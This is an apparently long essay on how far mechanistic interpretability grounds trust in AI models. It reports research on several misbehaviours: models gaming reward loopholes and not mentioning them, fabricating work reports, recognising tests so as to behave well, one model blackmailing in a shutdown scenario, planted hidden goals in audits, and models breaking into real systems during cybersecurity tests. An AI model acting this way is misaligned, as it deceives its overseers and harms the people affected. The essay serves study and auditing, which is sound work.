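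Someone deciding whether to rely on the network can use all three accounts without taking a view on whether it has reasons. Likewise, if researchers establish that the bank's network adds the same penalty to every applicant from Lucie's postcode, anyone with the table of borrowers can see that this is wrong for applicants with steady incomes. The reasons belong to the person who draws that conclusion. A faithful account of the procedure can therefore be enough for the algorithm side of Lee and See's scheme, provided that somebody also knows the goal and the facts about the world. The goal has to come from outside mechanistic interpretability, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude explanations by purpose from it. They would accept an account of the heart's valves and muscles, but not the explanation that the heart is there to pump blood.

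Critics can answer that this explanation implicitly appeals to reasons. Anyone who says that the network penalizes a *postcode* is saying what some of its activity represents, and a purely causal description wouldn't mention postcodes. The explanation does attribute content to the network, but only of a modest kind. People can check that a pocket calculator's circuits represent the number 7 without deciding whether the calculator believes anything.

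The account also doesn't have to be at the lowest level. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts. In biology, a neuron's firing is a simple step in one mechanism and is itself produced by another, in which channels open and close. Neither level is more real than the other. Lucie needs to know only that the penalty exists, but an engineer who wants to remove it needs to know which weights produce it. Accepting several levels makes feature splitting less worrying, though it doesn't reconcile rival accounts at the same level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also worry that, in practice, researchers may be unable to get from low-level explanations to the higher-level ones people want, much as nobody would study a marketplace by starting from particle physics.

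### Which principles does it act on?

Trust in a person's integrity requires more, because it depends on the principles the person acts on, and good behavior isn't enough to show what those principles are. Davidson mentions James, who goes to church to please his mother. James might enjoy pleasing her or think it his duty, and his behavior at church would look the same either way. Knowing which it was would affect what people expect him to do when pleasing her stops being enjoyable.

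Sellars makes a similar point about rules. A person follows a rule in the full sense only if their knowledge or belief that the circumstances are of a certain kind helps bring about the action. Regularity alone is not enough, or lightning and thunder would be following a rule. This condition is both a demand for justification and a claim about causes, and researchers can test the causal claim.

An AI assistant that never opens files marked "private" might be responding to the word, or to a representation that the user hasn't given permission. Researchers could leave the word in place and change the activity that seems to represent permission. If the assistant then opens the file, its behavior depends on that representation and not on the word alone. They could also test it on unmarked files that are off limits for some other reason. Performance on ordinary files would never distinguish the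 two explanations, so here the mechanism bears directly on integrity. Someone with a stricter notion of principle will object that the assistant still can't defend its rule or see the point of it. But a user with something to lose cares first about what the assistant will respond to, and may be willing to leave that further question open.

However, finding the principle doesn't show that it is acceptable. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each withhold information the model has. The first detects a regulator's inspection and hides the model's ability to write malware. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care instead. A method that looks for suppressed information might flag all three as deceptive. Williams and colleagues would remove the first circuit and keep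 the other two because of what the people affected stand to lose and what they have a right to know, which nobody could learn from the circuits.

Even the word "deceptive" does more than describe the mechanism. On the standard philosophical view, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false, and whether AI models have intentions is controversial. If deception were instead defined by its effects on users, we could find it without looking inside the model. Still, we would be guessing at the ethical judgment if we didn't know the mechanism. While an inspector is watching, the circuit that reacts to inspections might behave identically to one that refuses all requests for malware, but only the first is a reason to distrust the model.

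One network can also account for only so much of a system's conduct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that mechanistic interpretability explains models, whereas people deal with systems, which may combine several models with tools and other software. The refusal Lucie received came from a network's score, a cutoff the bank chose, and perhaps a policy that no employee reviews small loans. To learn what principle the bank acted on, she will have to ask about all three.

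## Do a model's stated reasons match its mechanism?

Lucie's bank has to explain the network's score to her, because the network outputs only a number. A language model can write its own explanation when someone asks why it gave an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If such text reliably described what happens inside the model, anyone could get process knowledge by reading it.

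A model can give a reason that justifies its answer even if it reached the answer some other way. Davidson argued that the reasons behind an action are among its causes. If so, researchers can check a stated reason by changing what it mentions, either in the prompt or inside the model, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. To check this, they drew an attribution graph for the answer "95" in the same conversation. They found the same features they had seen when they gave the model only the sum. One path computed the rough size of the answer, and another computed its last digit.

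The model's explanation is a valid argument for 95, but as a description of its method it would mislead anyone trying to learn where the model is likely to make mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make that mistake with 32 + 41 because there is nothing to carry. A model that roughly estimates the sum and picks the nearest number with the right last digit could get 32 + 41 wrong. If its estimate were 79, it would answer 83 instead of 73.

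Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it learns to add through adjustments to its weights that improve its answers, so its explanation need not match the method it uses.

### Three math answers

Claude explained its addition after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads its own text as it writes, so the written steps can help produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three of the model's written solutions with the mechanisms that produced them.

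One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows the model computing the square root of 64, the step it needed, so the written reasoning matches the computation in this case.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, and the researchers conclude that the model was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting," in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. The claim about the calculator is certainly false, but it is less certain that the model was guessing, because a graph can miss part of a computation. It might miss, for instance, a tendency to favor digits that are common in cosines.

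The third solution needed the same cosine, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at 4. According to the graph, it had worked backward from the user's answer. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which determined the cosine it gave. Someone reading the solution would think the model had found the cosine first.

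Lindsey and colleagues tested this account in two ways. When they suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer. The model's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the user's number, but on the square root problem it always found that the root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself.

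The researchers showed that the model's written steps depended on the user's suggestion by changing the suggestion, which doesn't require looking inside the model. The graph showed that the model divided the suggestion by 5. It couldn't show why the model relied on the suggestion, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. The researchers also concede that they had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have.

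### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can run this kind of test on many questions because they can vary a hint without access to the model's internals. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. They used six types of hint, some of which pointed to wrong answers.

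When a model switches its answer after seeing a hint, the hint may not be the cause, since models sometimes change their answers for no obvious reason. Suppose that after a hint toward option A, 100 answers switch to A and 10 switch to each of the other wrong options. Then about 10 of the switches to A would probably have happened anyway, and the hint caused about 90. If the model mentions the hint in 25 of those 90 cases, its disclosure rate is about 28%.

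On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For many combinations of model and hint, the rate was below 20%. Training that rewarded correct final answers raised the rate at first, but it leveled off well below 100%. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a loophole that gave them a high score without doing the work. The models learned to use the loophole, but on most of the tasks they almost never mentioned it.

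These low rates don't show that the written steps contributed nothing to the answer. A model can use a hint without mentioning it and still do some of its reasoning in those steps. The hints also required very little computation, since the model only had to pick the option that a note recommended, whereas it may be unable to complete a long proof without writing anything down. A chain of thought could therefore be a poor guide to small influences but a much better one to long calculations.

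Chua and Evans (2025) report somewhat more encouraging results in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They tested seven types of cue, including misleading examples and leading follow-up questions from the user. Models trained to reason at length were much more reliable than ordinary models such as GPT-4o at describing the cues that influenced them. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training a model with a reward model, which scores its responses, makes its explanations less faithful. They caution that their tasks were artificial and that describing a cue is only one aspect of faithfulness.

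These models are old, and newer ones may respond to hints differently. Anthropic's later system cards report that hint tests stopped working on newer Claude models because the models no longer used the hints. Other researchers have found that such tests still mostly work, for example when the prompt says that a Stanford professor favors option A. Ignoring a hint is a sign of independence, but it doesn't show that a model explains itself honestly, because the hint had no influence to disclose.

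### Comparing a circuit with the text

A hint test measures a model's general tendency, but someone who has to rely on one response wants to know about that response, and there may be no obvious hint to vary. An attribution graph could help, but drawing and reading one for every word of a long chain of thought would take far too much work.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate the comparison. Its program goes through the chain of thought one sentence at a time and traces only a few words in each. To choose them, it first discards words that the model was almost certain to write, since these probably involve little reasoning. It then replaces each remaining word with an alternative, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next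 predictions change. It builds a small attribution graph from the words whose replacement causes the largest changes.

The program next builds two maps of the chain of thought, each with one point per sentence. One map positions each sentence by its attribution graph, and the other by the average of the model's activations on the sentence at a middle layer. Links join each sentence to the next and to later sentences that resemble it. The program then calculates how much it would have to shift the points and links of one map to match the other. A large shift suggests that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

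On four datasets, this method did better than the existing detectors Shen and colleagues compared it with. Most of those detectors judge only the text, so the result suggests that circuits contain useful extra evidence. However, the people who labeled the responses had to rely on outward signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody knows the true mechanism behind each response. The scores therefore measure agreement with those labels, and a detector could score well but still miss a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

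Both maps also come from inside the model, so the program compares how the model produces a sentence with how it represents that sentence. This is not quite the same as comparing the mechanism with what a reader understands the sentence to mean. The result is a single distance, so a person who receives a warning still has to find out which statement is wrong and what the model did instead.

### Words the model is ready to say

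If a model does some of its reasoning without writing it out, it would help to read that reasoning directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method for this, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For any point in the network, it lists the words that the activations there make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

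To build the lens, the researchers measure how small changes in the residual stream at one layer affect the final layer. Suppose that raising one of the numbers by 0.1 raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.3 on one prompt and by 0.2 on another, and lowers it by 0.2 on a third. The effects per unit are 3, 2 and −2, so the average is 1. The lens contains averages of this kind for all the numbers at once:

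J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in the chosen layer)

The average covers 1,000 prompts and, within each, effects on the same token and all later ones. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's last step, which turns the final layer's output into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

Averaging matters because the same representation has different effects on different prompts. A representation of a spider makes the model more likely to write "8" when the question is about legs, but it would have some other effect when the question is about silk. Its consistent effect across many prompts is to make the model more able to say "spider," so the lens returns that word.

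The researchers tried the lens on the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with "8" without writing "spider," but "spider" appeared in the readout from the middle layers. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed to "6."

They repeated this swap on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to fit the new step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. If the ant direction simply contained a bit of "6," both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

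Another experiment tested whether the directions that the lens finds affect the model's answers more than the rest of its representation does. The researchers built a separate representation of each intermediate step by averaging the model's activations on prompts that imply it. They split this into a part that J-lens directions can express, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the model from passing the change back into the J-lens directions. So the lens captures only a small part of what the model represents about a spider, but that part has most of the effect on the answer to this kind of question.

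Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the model's activity a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains the idea by comparison with people, who can describe planning a shopping trip but mostly can't describe adjusting their posture. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

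The comparison may help explain why Claude's account of its addition was wrong. Models can report some of their internal states quite well. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it, and replacing soccer with rugby changed the report to "Rugby." But other processing never enters the workspace, and the model may have no information about it when asked. Two-digit addition could be an example, although the researchers did not test this.

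### Concepts or steps?

A J-lens readout lists words, such as "spider," "legs" and "eight," but doesn't show how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the workspace as a collection of separate concepts and may miss any structure connecting them. Chalmers's worry about "kill" and "humans" also applies, because both words could appear whether the model is representing a plan to kill humans or a prohibition against it.

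The order in which words appear in lens readouts can suggest the steps a model took. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the list about 70% of the way through the network, then 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers, which is the order the calculation requires. Patching activations at different depths also showed that the numbers affected the answer at about the depths where the lens had shown them. With both kinds of evidence, it is reasonable to say that the model went through these steps.

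Patching is essential because a word can appear in a readout without affecting the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in both tasks.

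A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readouts. When the model continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its lines in about the right place, so something inside it must keep track of their length. But numbers appeared in the readouts only when the researchers asked how long a line was or asked for the first letter of that number. A word's absence from the readouts is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the information.

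The lens also has more ordinary limits. It works only for words that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate entries. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones. Swaps failed more often when a concept was only weakly present in the lens beforehand. Weak presence was common for small numbers, which the model may represent in a way the lens doesn't capture.

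The R-lens modifies the J-lens by changing how the averages trace effects back through the network, to make readouts from early layers more faithful. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching versions of both lenses for eight models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a J++ lens that builds on the R-lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate average for each, and gives little or no weight to clusters that produce poor readouts. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. The output is still a list of words, and the improvements make that list more accurate without showing how the words relate to each other.

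The lens takes little compute to run, only one matrix multiplication per layer once the averages are known. Visitors to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, can try it on the open model Qwen with the same question about the spider.

### When written steps do the work

The same research provides some of the best evidence that chains of thought can matter. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer many factual questions, but the heaviest version of this removal reduced its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider almost to zero.

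Gurnee and colleagues also tried it on grade-school math problems. The model lost much more accuracy when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. They take this to mean that the model wrote down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its workspace. If so, the written steps were part of the process, and changing them would probably have changed the answer.

In other settings, a model's written argument can defend a choice it would not have made itself. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of options with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then began its reply for it with the option it had previously rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. Meanwhile, the word "BUT" appeared prominently in the J-lens readout, far more than when the reply began with the option it preferred.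 Someone who read only the reply would have taken the argument for the model's own view. When the researchers began the reply with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about somebody else's preferences, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

A stated reason can also be a real cause without being the whole explanation. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5 usually declined to blackmail the executive, and its written reasoning often began by calling the scenario a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake," "scenario" and "simulation," the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

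So the model's belief that it was in a test, or whatever those directions represent, contributed to its good behavior. But the model still declined to blackmail in most of the altered runs, often giving as its reason that blackmail is wrong. A reader couldn't have known from the original responses how much each consideration influenced the model, which matters to anyone who plans to use it outside a test.

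Some evidence suggests that training a model to state better reasons can change the process. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it only on what to say when asked to reflect on its principles. They then tested it without that question, on transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. The model had to write a progress report, which graders scored from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection, the average rose to 0.22.

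This suggests that what a model would say about its principles and what it does can depend on the same internal representations. However, in a second test of honesty, removing similar directions reversed only part of the improvement, so some of the change must have had another cause.

### Less on the page

People have so far had some reason to trust written reasoning on long tasks, because a model that can't finish a calculation silently has to write part of it down. That reason is getting weaker. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor for problems than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

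Neither report shows that the newer models hide anything. A model that can do a calculation internally may still write it out, and a short explanation may be accurate even if it is incomplete. But a reader can no longer assume that the model had to write out the important steps of a hard problem, so internal tests become more necessary. The J-lens can't fully replace the missing text, since Gurnee and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for monitoring. It could miss a plan that has no single-word name, or a bad behavior so well trained that it no longer passes through the workspace.

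A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its mechanism doesn't always matter. A reader who can follow a proof can accept its conclusion whether or not the model found it that way, just as anyone can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95 by carrying the one. The mismatch matters when the reader can't check the argument, or wants to use it to predict what the model will do in the next case. Fluent writing isn't enough then, because the stated reason has to be evidence of how the model reached its answer.

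In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. It suggested asking about her vision and explained that her symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, driven mainly by the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. For this patient, at least, the written reason was among the causes of the suggestion.

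The other patient was the 45-year-old man with swollen ankles. The model justified its question about chest pain by writing that such pain could indicate acute coronary syndrome, among other conditions, and would make the case more urgent. This explanation is medically sound, but the graph for his case had left it unclear how the model arrived at the question. Both patients' explanations are clear, relevant and confident, and a doctor who had only the text could not tell that just one of them had passed a test.

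## Does knowing the mechanism predict behavior in new situations?

The thermostat's owner could work out, without waiting for a cold night, that a sunny wall would keep the heating off until the room fell below 10 degrees. Lee and See wrote that people can estimate a system's performance in this way, from an understanding of its process. An account of a neural network's mechanism should allow the same kind of prediction. If it doesn't, it's hard to see why it should make anyone trust the network more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting behavior in new situations among the field's unsolved problems.

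### Proving how accurate a network is

The most exacting predictions so far concern very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running a network on all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and the record of the calculation counts as a proof of that accuracy. But the proof is very long, and the method is impossible for a language model, which has too many possible inputs to run. Gross and colleagues asked whether someone who understands the mechanism can prove nearly as much with far less calculation.

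The network's single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 31 gets about 3.4 times as much as 30 and nearly 12 times as much as 29. The order of the numbers has little effect.

For the input 12, 40, 55, 30, the right answer is 55. The 30 has a special role because the network produces its answer at the last position, while the 12 and the 40 are only distractions. Since the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, two different distractions together can't do more harm than the worse of them would alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right whenever only one of the two appears alongside the 55 and the 30, it is also right when both appear. A program therefore has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four, about 64³ (262,144) in total, using the least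 favorable order for each.

Shorter proofs rely on more of the mechanism. For instance, attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so a program can group all sufficiently small numbers together and use the worst case for the whole group.

| Proof | What it takes from the mechanism | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
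| Combinations of three numbers | How the head mixes what it copies | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | Also how attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees fall because the account is not perfectly accurate. Ordinary ablation sets an unexplained part to zero or to its average, but a proof has to assume the value that would do the most harm, so every gap in the account lowers the guarantee. The guarantee also falls when the proof itself is less careful. A cruder version of the last proof, which in effect lets the same number take different values in different parts of the calculation, guarantees only 34.9%.

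A mistaken account can reduce the guarantee to nothing, but it can't produce a false one, because the proof holds whether or not the account is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a check on both accuracy and simplicity, since an accurate account gives a higher guarantee and a simple one gives a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this in their own networks, where a proof of the same length could guarantee more accuracy when a network's attention followed the simple rule about size more closely.

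Even a good accuracy guarantee doesn't identify which inputs a network will get wrong. A guarantee of at least 95.3% allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, though these networks actually give about 13,000. The method also requires an exact definition of a right answer. This is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has such a definition for good medical advice.

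### Why the proofs stay small

The main obstacle to longer proofs is that small errors add up. Suppose a network has 10,000 unexplained contributions, each randomly +1 or −1. They mostly cancel, so their total is usually around 100 in size, but someone who can't prove that they cancel has to allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of three tables of weights that the network multiplies together. Each simplification was nearly accurate, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

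With several layers, the errors can also grow from one to the next. If K is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input, then

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

If K = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and about 102 after ten.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) improved on the first results with proofs for networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the proofs guaranteed an accuracy close to the true one. The paper also used the proofs to choose between rival accounts of how these networks work, and its own account gave higher guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier ones.

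People have also had to write a separate proof for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method that starts from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that one set of features covers many layers at once. The paper tests the method on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, and obtains a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

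Much of the error came from neurons that respond to several features at once, because the proof follows only the strongest feature at each neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature supplied about 30% of the total. Training with an extra penalty raised its share to 80% but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. With a less severe penalty, the researchers could discard all but the strongest feature at each neuron and still keep 63% of what the full set recovered, compared with 10% in the ordinary crosscoder. This is progress, but a proof about Claude is still a long way off. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods based on proof and verification still worked only on small models as of August 2026.

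Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might get further by giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take roughly this approach in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron turns negative values into zero, its average output is about 0.40. The researchers carry averages and similar summaries from layer to layer, with corrections where the true distribution isn't a bell curve.

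In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method gave smaller errors than running random inputs with the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was greatest for rare events, which random testing is likely to miss. If a network fails on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing the failure. However, the networks in this study were untrained, with random weights, so they had no learned mechanism to understand. Trained networks may be harder to estimate, and an estimate, unlike a proof, doesn't guarantee its result.

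### Searching for a hidden behavior

For large models, researchers have to settle for the looser test of whether looking inside a model helps someone discover how it will behave. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which involved exploiting the way its responses were scored. Four teams that didn't know the goal then searched for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result was encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and the same people can't repeat the search once they know the goal.

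Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search any number of times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behavior, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses and succeeds if one of them is right.

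With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tools didn't use the model's internals. One of them raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second language model write many opening passages and collecting the target model's continuations of each. The tools that did use internals gave mixed results. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more thoroughly against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest by changing their activations, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

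Two cases help to explain these numbers. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behavior in one such model in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. Two of the outside tools did better, with 15 of 16. Another behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. Here the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, an excellent clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

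So interpretability helped on some models, but less than better questioning did. A more capable agent might make better use of the same clues. The autoencoder was also applied to activations from only 50 general prompts, where a behavior that appears only in special circumstances may leave no trace. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviors instilled by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves. The agent never saw the training data, so the benchmark doesn't show how much internal tools would help an auditor who could read that data.

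Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself looks more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared activations before and after extra training, and inferred what the training had been about significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in the same way, which also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

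Shone and Dunlap also report a case where the mechanism and the outputs support different predictions. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who saw only the test scores would expect the model to be harmless in other situations too, but someone who knew the knowledge was still there would expect that a different prompt or a little more training might bring it back.

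### Competition from simpler tools

Many safety tasks only require a detector, and researchers can build one without understanding much about how the model works. A linear probe, for example, computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags the input if the sum is high enough. Researchers train the probe to set these weights using labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The probe might learn to rely on an incidental feature of the examples, such as their length, and then fail on other kinds of requests.

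*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes made from a few sparse autoencoder features "by and large" didn't do better on unfamiliar data. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had predicted that they would, because people can read the features and the probes have fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns. The team had similarly poor results when it used the features to make models unlearn things. It decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, although it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

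This comes close to directly testing whether readable parts lead to better predictions, and the result was disappointing. But it tested features rather than algorithms. Knowing how the model uses its features should help with predicting unfamiliar cases, and a person can know what each feature in a probe responds to without knowing that.

Anthropic's tests of single neurons in open models had somewhat better results. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at the passages that activate them and at what they contribute to the output, and then used them as detectors without training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behavior. They are therefore most attractive when nobody has examples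 of the problem yet, which is common with new kinds of misbehavior.

In a preliminary note from May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing that feature will change the model's behavior. This is early evidence that knowing the mechanism helps with prediction, though the predictions are about the effects of an intervention, not what the model will do without one.

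### Tests that models recognize, and incidents

Evidence from inside a model has already corrected at least one misleading test result. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior, and the rate had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Lindsey's team at Anthropic then took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test," and subtracted it while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

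The original score poorly predicted how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test, and the intervention gave a better prediction. The intervention didn't require a circuit or an attribution graph, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the single direction. Still, the 8% figure doesn't measure behavior in real use. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and the DeepMind researchers see a central difficulty in showing that a change in behavior comes from removing the model's suspicion rather than from disturbing the model in some other way.

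Researchers have also begun to use internal evidence after something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

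A log of a model's commands can show what it did, but is less useful for finding out whether it thought the target was a simulation. That belief matters a lot for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere. A model that mistook a real company for a simulation might behave well once it has better information, while one that recognized the company was real and carried on is dangerous in a wider range of situations. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which details of the situation drove its decision, and that interpretability is a natural way to find out.

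Even excellent internal evidence would leave some questions open. Suppose investigators find that a representation of "this is real" was active just before a break-in. They still have to show that the model's later steps used it. If removing a detail from the prompt prevents the break-in, that detail mattered, but other details might have the same effect in another test. Judging whether the model's conduct was reckless requires a standard for what it should have done with the evidence it had, as well as an understanding of the mechanism.

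Knowing why one incident happened also may not be enough to prevent the next. Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A company could correctly identify the cause of a break-in, train the model not to do it again, and find that the training works only in very similar situations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also warns against overgeneralizing from mechanisms, especially when scientists assume that a model's mechanism is also nature's. It advises them to treat the mechanism as a source of hypotheses to test separately, which seems like good advice for incident investigators too.

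### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

These successes mostly consist of finding something wrong. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is harder, as it was with the comma-counting mechanism, because the auditor needs reason to think that the audit would have found one if it existed.

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden fault, and that an audit finds the fault 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds something, the matter is settled. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to

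(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

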